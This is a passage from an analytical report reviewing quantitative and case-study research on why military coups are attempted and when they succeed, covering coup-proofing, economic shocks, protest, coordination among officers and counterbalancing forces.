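Powell's results also challenge earlier research, including Londregan and Poole's, that found fewer coups in richer countries. National income has no significant effect when the attempt equation includes spending per soldier. When the equation leaves out spending per soldier, income does have an effect, and moving from the 80th to the 20th percentile of income raises the probability of an attempt from .022 to .035. Powell concludes that the earlier studies may have omitted variable bias, meaning that they attributed to income the effect of a variable they left out.

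That conclusion is too strong if, as Powell also argues, wealth reduces coups by funding coup-proofing. Controlling for spending would then hide part of that effect, and the model without spending would give a better estimate of wealth's total effect.

### The journal article

Powell's 2012 journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, applies a selection model to data from 1961 to 2000. In its abstract he calls both structural coup-proofing and extra resources "effective deterrents of coup activity". This seems to contradict the dissertation, where rival forces had no significant effect on attempts.

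The dissertation and the 2012 article may differ partly in wording, because Powell uses "coup activity" in the dissertation for success rates as well as attempts. But later descriptions of the article suggest that the findings also differ. *Coup-proofing* (Jin 2024) reports that Powell found that paramilitary forces significantly reduce both attempts and success, while the number of ground-combat organisations affects neither. In the dissertation, both measures are associated with a lower chance of success, and neither affects attempts. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) cites the 2012 article for the claim that structural obstacles undermine the ability to attempt a coup.

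The two analyses cover different years, with the dissertation adding eight in which coups were rare. They also use different control variables. According to Hendrickson (2015), who reused the article's model of attempts in *Parsing the Relationship Between Coup Attempts and Civil Conflict Onsets*, that model includes the size of the military and an index of instability built from riots, strikes, protests, assassinations and government purges. The dissertation's equations include neither variable.

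The instability index could matter a good deal, because unrest may both lead rulers to expand their paramilitaries and encourage coups. If so, a model that omits unrest will make paramilitaries look less effective than they are. This could explain the weaker result in the dissertation, but so could the change of period. Either way, the finding about attempts is not firm, because it appears in one version and disappears in the other.

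### Later studies and other estimators

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argue that the relationship between rival forces and coup risk is U-shaped, which is another reason why rival forces might seem to have no effect. Splitting the military lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, and further splitting may raise it again. A model with only a linear term would average the falling and rising halves and could easily give an estimate near zero, like Powell's 0.009 for ground-combat organisations.

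Their data for 1975 to 1999 support the U-shape for attempts but not for outcomes. Powell's dissertation instead finds effects on outcomes but not attempts. Erica De Bruin's studies, as Jin summarises them, also find that counterbalancing doesn't prevent attempts but makes them less likely to succeed.

Jin thinks single indicators are part of the problem and combines several into one score, covering 76 countries from 1965 to 2005. The method, item response theory, resembles how examiners infer a pupil's ability from answers to many questions. The indicators include security forces outside the army's chain of command, civilians in cabinet posts, purges, and cuts in military spending.

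The last of these reverses Powell's scheme, in which *higher* spending protects the ruler. Jin leaves out measures that win soldiers over and defines coup-proofing as reducing the military's ability and raising the costs of an attempt. This choice is defensible, but the score mixes p and C from the plotter's decision, so it can't be used to separate ability from disposition.

Hendrickson uses a different estimator, the bivariate probit. Like Powell's model, it has two equations with correlated errors, but it applies when both outcomes are observed in every country-year. Her two outcomes are coup attempts and the start of civil conflicts. The correlation between the errors is consistently positive and significant, which suggests that unmeasured conditions raise the risk of both. This design would not work for coup success, because success or failure can't be observed in a year without an attempt.

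Another option is a multinomial logit, which would sort each country-year into one of three categories: no attempt, a failed attempt or a successful one. It requires no assumption about ρ, but it compares each kind of attempt with years with no attempt, so a researcher has to subtract one set of estimates from the other to learn what separates success from failure. Hendrickson rejects it for her question because a country can have a coup attempt and a new civil conflict in the same year. Coup data have a milder version of this problem, since a country can have both a failed and a successful attempt in one year.

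The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* returns to the two-stage probit and concludes that the anticipated chance of success significantly affects whether plotters act. A working paper from May 2024 applies the same kind of analysis to 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023. It finds more attempts under military and personalist regimes than under dominant-party ones, but success rates of about half across regime types. The paper interprets this as a sign that plotters everywhere wait for good odds. They may, but the pattern would be the same if regime type affected only how much officers wanted power, not their chances of success. Neither equation includes the measure of expected success needed to distinguish these explanations.

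The working paper does report ρ, which it estimates at 0.71 with a p-value of 0.445. It interprets the lack of significance as evidence that selection bias is weaker than expected. But 0.71 is a strong correlation, and a p-value that high means only that the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The paper excludes only one variable from the success equation, the number of previous coups, and that variable has no significant effect on attempts, so it does little to help estimate ρ.

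## Do economic crisis, lost legitimacy and protest make soldiers willing to intervene?

Powell used spending per soldier as a stand-in for how content soldiers are. Other researchers look for plotters' motives outside the military, in weak economies, unpopular governments and protests. Some of these conditions precede coup attempts fairly reliably. But each could lead to a coup by making one easier to carry out, without making any officer want it more. Several researchers who study these conditions prefer that explanation.

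### Income and growth

Londregan and Poole argued that poor countries have more coups. Another claim is that a country is more likely to have a coup when its economy is doing badly by its own standards. A poor country can grow quickly and a rich one can slump, so researchers test the first claim with income per head and the second with its yearly growth rate.

A slump could plausibly make officers more willing to act. Rulers buy the loyalty of soldiers and officials with pay and favours, and a ruler short of money has less to offer. This worsens the plotter's present situation, so the threshold p* falls. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, start from nearly the same decision rule but list weak growth among the conditions that raise p. They reason that plotters must expect the public and much of the elite to accept a new regime, and that this is easier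 to believe when the economy is weak.

They mainly wanted to find out which proposed causes of coups still hold when the model changes. They collected 42 earlier studies and found no agreed set of variables. Even income per head, the most common, appeared in only 33. Without an agreed set, a researcher can add and remove control variables until a favourite cause becomes statistically significant. Extreme bounds analysis prevents this by running all the combinations.

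Seven terms stayed in every model: income, growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before, and the months since its last coup (entered as is, squared and cubed). To test another variable, such as strikes, the researchers added it to these seven, along with every combination of zero to three of the other 58 candidates. There are 32,568 such combinations, which gave about that many estimates of the effect of strikes. They did this for all 59 candidates, comparing countries within the same region. They then repeated it comparing each country only with itself at other times, which left 51 candidates because eight never change. In total they ran more than three million models, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

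In the original version of the method, a variable passed only if its estimate stayed on the same side of zero in every model, even after adding or subtracting two standard deviations, so a single unusual model could make it fail. Gassebner and colleagues use a milder rule that the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed in 1997. They pool the estimates and measure how much of the combined distribution lies on one side of zero. A score of 0.5 means the distribution is split evenly between positive and negative, and a score of 1 means it lies entirely on one side. A variable passes at 0.9, though some economists want 0.95.

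| Variable | Score, countries compared within regions | Score, each country compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the previous year | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| Income per head | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Government crises | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Purges | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| General strikes | 0.931 | 0.881 |
| Riots | 0.857 | 0.910 |
| Anti-government demonstrations | 0.874 | 0.871 |
| Spending per soldier | 0.732 | 0.639 |
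| Change in military spending | 0.610 | 0.572 |
| Number of rival military organisations | 0.506 | 0.624 |

Growth passes both tests and income passes neither, but the effect of growth is modest. By the average estimate, a seven-point drop in growth raises the chance of a coup attempt by about 0.1 percentage points a month, or a little over one point a year.

Passing the test doesn't show why a variable matters. Slow population growth also passes, although Wells had expected fast growth to cause coups and nobody has a good explanation for the reverse. Government crises have the highest score of the added variables, but the source counts as a crisis any fast-moving situation that threatens to bring down the regime, which is close to the outcome the models predict.

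Arbatli (2020), a literature review in *Armies in Politics*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the economy, listing income among the consistently robust predictors and economic crisis among the inconsistent ones. Both conclusions can be accurate. By a count from the appendix to Gassebner and colleagues, income was statistically significant in 19 of the 33 studies that included it, and growth in only 8 of 21. But the 33 studies used different controls. Poor countries are also more likely to have had coups before, and once every model includes a country's coup history, income adds little.

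### Droughts and oil prices

Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, argued that studies disagreed about how growth affects coups partly because they measured growth badly. He compared growth rates from four standard datasets on GDP per head and found that they correlate at only .49 to .78. He also argued that earlier studies were wrong to lump temporary slumps together with lasting ones.

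In his theory, both kinds of slump raise the chance that a coup will succeed, but a lasting one also shrinks what the new ruler would win. The earlier plotter, with B = 1 and C = 3, needs p to exceed 0.75. If a drought raises p from 0.7 to 0.8, he acts. If a permanent collapse raises p by the same amount but halves B, his threshold rises to 3/3.5, or about 0.86, so he doesn't act.

Kim used rainfall and temperature to isolate temporary economic slumps. Politics doesn't cause droughts, so he could estimate how much of each year's growth came from the weather and use only that part to predict coup attempts. For lasting shocks, he used oil prices, which have long-lived effects on oil exporters' income.

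In ordinary regressions, Kim found that a drop in growth of one standard deviation (6 to 8 percentage points) raised the probability of a coup attempt by 0.08 to 0.6 percentage points. With the weather method, the same drop raised it by 9 to 11 percentage points. Slumps driven by oil prices had little effect.

The direction of this result is believable, but the size is suspicious. The average yearly chance of an attempt is about 5 percent, so Kim's estimate implies that a bad year roughly triples it. Poor measurement can't easily explain why the weather estimate is at least 15 times the ordinary one. Random error shrinks an estimated effect, but if the four datasets make independent errors, the correlations of .49 or more between them imply that it shrinks by about half at most. Datasets that use the same national statistics may share errors, in which case the correlations would understate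 the problem. The weather also affects growth most in poor farming countries, where governments may be easier to topple.

Weather may also affect coups by some route other than growth. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, used rainfall to isolate the effect of urban protest, and found that rain-related protest made coup attempts more likely in 39 African countries between 1990 and 2007. If rain affects protest directly, for instance by keeping people indoors, Kim has attributed some of the effect of protest to growth. If rain hurts the economy and officers react to that, Gerling has attributed some of the effect of growth to protest. The two studies are compatible only if weather affects growth, growth affects protest, and protest affects coups, with no other links among them. Kim does find that part of the effect of growth on coups runs through protest.

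The weak effect of oil prices is also the best hint in Kim's study that disposition matters, since it suggests that plotters hold back when there is less to win. But oil prices mostly affect growth in oil exporters, whose governments may be unusual in other ways, such as having more money to spend on their armies.

### Pay, budgets and dismissals

In Powell's dissertation, national income had no significant effect once he controlled for spending per soldier. According to Gassebner and colleagues, he insisted in his 2012 article that military characteristics matter more than economic ones. In their analysis, however, economic growth is a robust predictor of coups and no military characteristic is.

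The disagreement over the military variables is smaller than it looks. Gassebner and colleagues tested only straight-line effects, so they would have missed the U-shaped relationship that Böhmelt and Pilster found for rival forces. They also seem to have entered spending per soldier in plain dollars, although they used logarithms for total military spending. This treats an extra $1,000 per soldier as equally important in Zaire and in Norway. Their summary of Powell's 2012 article lists the size of the army, instability and military rule as significant, but not spending per soldier, so spending per soldier doesn't firmly support his case for the military variables.

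Many scholars still think soldiers' own grievances matter most. *Grist to the mill of subversion* (Gläßel, González and Scharpf, 2020) cites Eric Nordlinger, who in 1977 called the military's corporate interests "easily the most important interventionist motive". These are its interests as an organisation, namely money, unity, a good reputation, and control over its own recruitment, promotions and operations. Grievances about them need not involve pay. In 1961 French generals tried to oust President de Gaulle because they saw his talks with Algerian insurgents as contempt for their sacrifices.

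The change in military spending, the obvious measure of grievance, has one of the lowest scores in the table, but this is only weak evidence against the grievance theory. Rulers don't cut the pay of officers they fear, so most cuts happen where cutting is safe, which makes cuts look harmless in the data. Yearly budgets also don't record who lost a post. The variable for purges passes, but it covers political opponents of every kind, so the result may have nothing to do with dismissed officers.

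Within countries fighting insurgents, Gläßel and colleagues find fewer coup attempts where troops are better funded (a coefficient of −0.33, with a standard error of 0.12). Military spending also tends to rise after coups, especially successful ones, which is some evidence of what soldiers stand to gain.

Brett Casper, a political scientist, found that countries under International Monetary Fund programmes had more coups, and argued that the loan conditions stop governments from handing out benefits to the civilian elite. This is a clear case of disposition, because the ruler's supporters lose something they had. But participation in a programme scores only 0.60 and 0.67 in the extreme bounds analysis, and countries usually ask the Fund for help when they are already in trouble.

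### Lost legitimacy

For the purposes of these studies, a government is legitimate if people accept its right to rule. Officers who think a government has lost that right may feel entitled to remove it, which would change their disposition. They may also expect fewer people to defend it, which would change p.

Nobody has polled officers across 150 countries, and in most autocracies polls of the public aren't much use. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and each has problems:

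- **Democracy.** Elected governments should have more legitimacy, but democracy scores 0.62 and 0.53 in the extreme bounds analysis. If anything, democracies have slightly more attempts. Autocrats may make up for lower legitimacy by spending more on preventing coups.
- **The age of the regime.** It fails the first test and barely passes the second, with the wrong sign. Older regimes have slightly more attempts.
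- **Expert ratings of political stability.** These pass both tests, but they cover less than a third as many country-months as most other variables. A rater who has just watched a coup will also mark the country down, so the rating partly records the event it is supposed to explain.
- **Repression.** More repressive governments have more coup attempts, in both tests. Gassebner and colleagues had expected fewer, because a failed plotter faces harsher punishment (a higher C). The result could reflect lost legitimacy, but rulers who expect a coup also tend to become more repressive.

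Naunihal Singh, who studies how coups are organised, doubts that public opinion influences plotters. He argued that citizens are unhappier when growth is low, so low growth should bring more coups if opinion matters. He saw no such link. Kim replied that the link exists once growth is measured properly, and that large protests can stand in for public opinion in autocracies. His reply shows that officers may respond to the public's anger, but they could do so without sharing it. An officer who despises the protesters can still take a large crowd as a sign that the president is weak.

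### Protest as a signal

Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model members of the elite who will join a coup only if they expect enough others to join, but who can't safely ask each other. Citizens have a similar problem when deciding whether to protest. A large protest pools what many citizens know about the ruler, and everyone in the elite sees it.

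A made-up example shows why the visibility of a protest matters. Two colonels each have B = 1 and C = 3, so each needs a 75 percent chance of success. A coup can work only if both move, and then its chance is 0.90. Each colonel thinks the other is 60 percent likely to move, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54, and neither acts. Then a huge crowd fills the capital. Both colonels conclude that the government is slightly weaker than they thought, and put the chance of a joint coup at 0.92. That alone would raise the overall chance only to 0.55. But each colonel knows that the other has seen the crowd too, and now thinks the other is 90 percent likely to move. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83, and both act.

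Casper and Tyson call this overreaction, because the elite responds more strongly to a protest than the information in it justifies. In the example, protest affects the elite's decision only through p, since nobody has become angrier or more ambitious.

If protest matters because of the publicity it gets, it should have a larger effect where the media are free to report it, and Casper and Tyson find that it does. This test is better than most because a theory based only on grievance gives no obvious reason for the difference. But researchers count protests largely from press reports, which will miss more protests where the press isn't free. The resulting errors could make the effect look smaller there even if officers respond to protest in the same way everywhere.

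In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, Johnson and Thyne (2018) argue that protest encourages a coup by signaling that the regime is illegitimate, and that it helps plotters coordinate. They argue that it also makes foreign governments less likely to punish the coup leaders, which raises B because a new ruler who avoids sanctions keeps more of what he has won. Johnson and Thyne expected protests near the capital and nonviolent protests to matter most, and their data on individual protests from 1951 to 2005 supported both expectations.

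Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups* reports an analysis of 403 coup attempts in 150 countries. Protest near the capital raised the likelihood of an attempt by nearly 250 percent, while protest elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protest raised it by nearly 75 percent and violent protest by 13 percent. The Digest describes nonviolent protests as six times more effective than violent ones at bringing about a coup, but that figure compares the two percentage increases, not the resulting chances of an attempt. The data cover about 79,000 country-months, so the average chance of an attempt in a country is about 0.5 percent a month. Nonviolent protest would raise that to roughly 0.9 percent, violent protest to 0.6 percent and protest near the capital to 1.8 percent.

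Either disposition or ability can explain these results. Officers in the capital can see a protest there and are close to the buildings they would need to seize, which makes a coup easier. But a peaceful crowd also threatens the army. Conscripts have little training in policing unarmed people and may sympathise with them, so a general who orders them to shoot risks mass disobedience. He therefore has a motive to remove the president, which would spare him from giving that order.

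### Strikes and insurgencies

When an army is fighting guerrillas, soldiers are less likely to sympathise with protesters. Gläßel and colleagues argue that officers then suspect that the guerrillas are behind any peaceful protest. Strikes and demonstrations make officers think the government is losing control of the country, which raises their disposition to intervene. Guerrilla attacks don't have this effect, because officers see them as the desperate acts of a weakening enemy and have trained for fighting.

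In this account, only strikes raise the ability to stage a coup as well as the disposition, because they cost business owners money and give the plotters powerful allies outside the army. Demonstrations mostly involve students and dissidents, whose absence from work doesn't stop production. So if a coup requires both disposition and ability, only strikes, of the two, should lead to attempts.

One study tested whether unrest makes coup attempts more likely, using 1,056 country-years from 146 counterinsurgencies between 1950 and 2005. In its logistic model, each additional strike raises the log-odds of an attempt by 0.50 (standard error 0.17). The coefficients for demonstrations, guerrilla attacks and riots are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.01, and none is significant at the 5 percent level. The predicted risk of an attempt is 6.7 percent in a year with no strikes, about 10.6 percent with one and 46.2 percent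 with five. The range around the five-strike figure runs from 13.4 to 81.3 percent, so that estimate is not much use. In peacetime, the four kinds of unrest had similar, modest effects.

The timing also suggests that strikes are a better warning sign of a coup attempt than demonstrations. In weekly data for 1990 to 2017, strikes increased before coup attempts and stayed low afterwards, while demonstrations more often came after an attempt. Yearly counts can therefore mislead, because some of the demonstrations in a coup year are reactions to the coup.

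The regressions do not measure what officers wanted or whether businessmen backed them, so the paper relies on two case studies for evidence on both. In Argentina in 1975, during a wave of general strikes, officers met business leaders regularly in the offices of a director of Citroën. They discussed the make-up of a future government and the repression of supposed Marxists in the factories. The army took power on 24 March 1976. In Venezuela in the 1960s, guerrillas failed to win over the workers, business owners had no reason to want a coup, and the army as a whole never attempted one.

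The Venezuelan case fits the theory imperfectly. Soldiers revolted between 1959 and 1962, and any revolt that aimed to unseat the president would count as a failed coup attempt in the statistical data. The government was also improving conditions for the armed forces at the time, which would have reduced officers' disposition to intervene, with or without strikes.

### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests by mostly young people began in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, in late September 2025 and stayed mostly peaceful. After some weeks soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite army unit, joined them. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and on 14 October the military took power. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, claimed the interim presidency.

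The case seems to fit the combination that Johnson and Thyne find most strongly linked to coups, peaceful protest in the capital. It can also be compared with the coup of March 2009, when CAPSAT helped bring Rajoelina, a former mayor of the city, to power. The unit was evidently able to decide a struggle for the capital both times. If its strength was much the same, either its officers had turned against Rajoelina or the protests had convinced them that the rest of the army wouldn't defend him.

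Madagascar's protests could have made soldiers more willing to intervene, more able to, or both. To tell which, we would need to know whether CAPSAT's officers had wanted Rajoelina gone before September, and their own accounts are unreliable now that they have taken power. Protest alone isn't enough to make soldiers intervene, since the army stayed out of Nepal's uprising that same month.

Randrianirina also tried to look legitimate after taking power. He said that the High Constitutional Court had authorised his takeover, but allAfrica reports that his military council had announced the court's suspension only a day earlier. He presumably expected other officers or foreign governments to care about the claim, so legitimacy is a means of keeping power as well as a reason for seizing it.

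Some of the correlation between protests and coup attempts comes from how researchers decide when an attempt began. Chin, for example, dates the Madagascar attempt from the moment troops joined the demonstrations. Under that rule, a coup in which troops join demonstrators always follows a protest.

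## What makes a coup likely to succeed?

A coup usually starts with a small part of the army, and its outcome depends on what the rest of the armed forces do over the next hours or days. Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the other soldiers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. He drew on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. If he is right, the plotters' chance of success depends less on the forces they have than on whether other soldiers expect them to win.

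### Battles, votes and coordination

Luttwak's handbook treats a coup much like a battle, in which the more competent side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, summarizes Singh's reply that both sides belong to the same country and want to rule it without ruining it in a civil war. They are therefore reluctant to use much force, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees, which would explain why coups cause so few deaths. But strength could also decide a coup without a fight, if the weaker side can see that it would lose.

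Other writers compare a coup to an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the plot against Hitler of 20 July 1944 was "the last ballot in Nazi Germany, held only among the generals". Singh's interviews in Ghana gave him a reason to doubt this view too. Most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They looked after themselves and their soldiers by choosing the side more likely to win.

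Singh instead calls a coup a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer may join plotters he dislikes because he expects his colleagues to join them.

### A game with two stable outcomes

A small example shows how this works. A coup has begun, and two colonels who weren't part of the plot must each choose a side without knowing what the other will do. Colonel A dislikes the president and Colonel B likes him, but both would hate to end up fighting each other. These made-up payoffs describe their position:

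| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | 0 each |
| **A backs the government** | 0 each | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

If both players back the coup, neither gains by switching sides alone, because he would then get 0. The same is true if both back the government. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs don't determine which one will happen.

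Whether a coup succeeds depends on what the colonels expect each other to do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B backing the coup. Backing the coup is then worth 3q to A, and backing the government is worth 2(1 − q), so A backs the coup when 3q > 2 − 2q, or q > 0.4. B prefers the president, so by the same calculation he backs the coup only when he thinks the probability that A will back it is above 0.6.

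If each colonel thinks the other is 70 percent likely to back the coup, both back it, including B. If each puts the chance at 30 percent, both stay with the government, including A. The colonels' preferences and their troops are the same in both cases. (There is also an unstable balance, where A backs the coup with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each is then indifferent, so a slight change in expectations tips them one way or the other.)

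To add firepower to the example, suppose A's brigade is strong enough to win any clash, so that whenever the colonels take different sides, A gets 1 instead of 0 and B gets −1. A's threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.33 and B's from 0.6 to 0.57. In this example, a large military advantage matters less than a rumour that moves expectations from 30 to 70 percent, though the advantage could matter more with other payoffs.

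According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh's book models a coup as a game that economists call the battle of the sexes. In this game, plotters and governments both rush to make public statements because a broadcast tells each officer what his colleagues have heard, while a private message changes only what he thinks himself. In Casper and Tyson's model, large protests before a coup can have a similar effect.

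In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh gives the example of Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a harder case for the battle view because the country's top officers supported it. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's supporters spread the idea that the plotters were decrepit and that soldiers were leaving them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey, and they cancelled an attack on the parliament. But if the troops would in fact have disobeyed because they sympathised with Yeltsin, the election view explains the case equally well.

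### Ideology, civilians and the limits of the theory

Singh concludes that ideology and street demonstrations hardly affect whether a coup succeeds. Orbach accepts most of the coordination theory but disputes this part, citing two coups that Singh's dataset excludes because they happened before 1950.

In the German plot of 1944, the conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them. This swayed some officers while it was unclear whether Hitler was alive. Once they learned that he had survived, the claim was no longer believable, because everyone assumed that ordinary soldiers wouldn't act against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers seized much of the city centre, and some undecided officers began to think the rising would succeed. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put it down, and no senior officer could keep supporting it.

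The emperor's order fits the coordination theory in one respect, since it let every officer predict what the others would do, but only because officers already believed in his authority. The game can represent such beliefs as payoffs. If B strongly opposes the coup, so that joining a successful one is worth only 0.5 to him, his threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. If he would rather fight than join, no expectation will persuade him. Officers' values therefore affect how easily their expectations can be changed, even if most of those Singh interviewed didn't think of their choice as political.

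Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, where officers had lived through several coups. In *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, Anderson (2016) suggests that countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from countries like Chile, where the 1973 coup was a sharp break. An officer in the first kind of country may care less about who governs because he expects another coup soon.

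Civilians may also affect whether a coup succeeds. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, accept Singh's model but think he understates the importance of public support. They quote the Brazilian general Golbery do Couto e Silva, who took part in several coup attempts. He said that activists on either side are always a minority in the army, and that public opinion helps convince the rest. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, protests against a coup by the presidential guard showed that the guard didn't control most of the country. Within four days, leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the government.

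In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and announced their coup, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the attempt. Orbach sees this as evidence that street demonstrations matter, and that a single broadcast matters less when people have many other sources of news. Singh's theory can explain the case too, because Erdoğan's appearance and the crowds both changed what soldiers expected.

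That flexibility is also a weakness. In *The Strategy Bridge*'s review, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Singh attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup in Venezuela to poor messaging, because the plotters put out a garbled statement. In the Ghanaian attempt of 1967, the plotters controlled the message, but loyal officers still arrested them. If a failed broadcast shows that the message was poor, and a successful coup shows that it was good, the theory can explain any result. A stricter test would measure what officers expected before the outcome was known, but this is very hard to do.

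### Success by rank

The clearest statistical pattern in Singh's work is that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, reports Singh's success rates as almost 70 percent for coups led by generals, just over 40 percent for those led by majors and colonels, and under 30 percent for those led by junior officers and enlisted men.

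Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found an even wider gap in a dataset of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. They divide plotters by political position, not strictly by rank. "Elite officers" already belong to the ruling group, for example as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a junta. All others are "combat officers", including generals with no political role.

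| Led by | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

Albrecht and colleagues publish the two success rates and the totals, and each group's number of successes can be calculated from them. The familiar success rate of about one half is therefore an average of two very different groups.

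Classifying plotters by rank often gives a different result from classifying them by their position in government. Egypt's 1952 coup included General Naguib, but Colonel Nasser led it from outside the government, so it counts as a combat-officer coup. When Nasser moved against Naguib two years later, he belonged to the ruling junta, so that coup counts as an elite one. According to data that record only rank, 49 of the combat-officer coups included a general and 40 of the elite coups did not.

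The gap also helps explain differences between regions. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows how many coups would have succeeded in each region if elite and combat officers there had succeeded at their worldwide rates.

| Region | Attempts | Led by elite officers | Actual successes | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 62 | 83 | 82 |
| Americas | 142 | 60 | 71 | 70 |
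| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 29 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 34 | 35 | 34 |
| Europe | 15 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The expected numbers of successes are within about one of the actual numbers in every region except Europe, which had only 15 attempts. Applying the overall success rate of 48 percent to every region would be less accurate, giving about 87 successes in sub-Saharan Africa and 30 in Asia. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the table shows no sign that coups are much easier in one region than another once we account for who led them.

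### Why insiders succeed more often

Singh attributes generals' greater success to their connections and authority, which let them make a coup look already decided. Albrecht and colleagues similarly argue that elite officers are better able to coordinate. But the other views also predict that generals will succeed more often, because generals command more troops than captains do and may have more moral authority with other officers.

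Hale's account of Turkey suggests a simpler reason. When the most senior officers lead a coup, as in 1980, middle-ranking officers only have to follow orders. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital, but the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war. Rank isn't decisive, though. The 1960 coup succeeded even though middle-ranking officers began it, recruited four generals only at a late stage, and were opposed by the chief of the general staff.

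Plotters' willingness to take risks may also account for part of the gap. The working paper *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the danger, so the success rate measures their balance of risk and reward. The success rate then equals the threshold p* = C / (B + C), where C is the loss from failure and B is the gain from success. For elite officers, a rate of 0.764 implies that the loss from failure is about 3.2 times the gain from success. For combat officers, a rate of 0.29 implies that it is about 0.4 times the gain.

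The figure for elite officers is believable, because they already hold good positions and can wait for better odds. The figure for combat officers is harder to accept. Turkey executed Aydemir after his second attempt, and it is difficult to see why a colonel would value gaining power more than twice as much as keeping his life. Some combat officers probably overrate their chances. Still, if generals are more selective about when to act, part of the gap in success reflects disposition rather than ability.

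### How counterbalancing makes coups fail

Powell's estimates link rival armed forces to a lower success rate, but they don't show how such forces make a coup fail. Rival forces may make a coup harder to organise. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters can't easily reach an agreement with them beforehand. Members of a rival force may also have a reason to resist. A presidential guard owes its position to the president, and its members may expect a new ruler to disband it.

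In the two-colonel game, if B commands a guard that a new ruler would dissolve, he gains little from joining a successful coup. He will therefore join only when he is nearly certain it will succeed. A knows this, so A is also less likely to join. As a result, the guard can stop a coup without being stronger than the army.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested the two explanations with data on states' security forces and case studies of 16 coup attempts, and the evidence favoured resistance. She expanded the work into a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, 12 of the 16 attempts failed and four succeeded. The book reports that military strength correlates only weakly with counterbalancing and coup success, so large armies probably don't explain her result.

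Guards may also help by physically protecting the president. Using data on coups from 1950 to 2017, Matthews (2025) found in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard* that coups were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader. The paper also found that capture was less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard. A leader who is still free can speak to the army, as Erdoğan did. But plotters who are already winning find it easier to capture the leader, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of capture.

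### What happens to attempts

De Bruin found no sign that rival forces deter coup attempts. The risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a new rival force. Soldiers may see the new force as a threat to their budget and status and want to act before it is ready to fight.

As with Powell's estimates, though, rulers may be building new forces because they already expect a coup, and *The Strategy Bridge*'s review notes that De Bruin can't rule this out. The review also reports that the increase appeared for new militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarised police. De Bruin's case studies fit this only in part. The governments of Sierra Leone and Cuba built up militarised police and were not overthrown, and Mali's fell after creating a militia, but Ghana's fell after creating a presidential guard.

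The U-shape that Böhmelt and Pilster found for attempts may be compatible with De Bruin's result. They measure how divided a military already is, while De Bruin's result concerns the year in which the division deepens. A ruler could be in more danger in the year a second force is set up and safer afterwards. The two studies do conflict on whether attempts succeed, since Böhmelt and Pilster found no effect on outcomes. However, their data cover only 25 years, so they had fewer attempts to compare and could have missed a real effect.

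Different measures of counterbalancing may explain some of the disagreement. In a book note published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), one of Gassebner's co-authors writes that he would have liked to see how De Bruin's results change with other indicators.

A ruler might still gain from a new force that provokes coup attempts. Powell estimated that the success rate of attempts was .69 with low counterbalancing and .36 with high counterbalancing. If a new force reduced the rate by that much, attempts would have to rise by about 90 percent before the ruler was more likely to lose power. Rulers may also be able to choose a safer time to create the force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators split their forces without provoking retaliation, building on research on the importance of timing.

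### The price of a divided army

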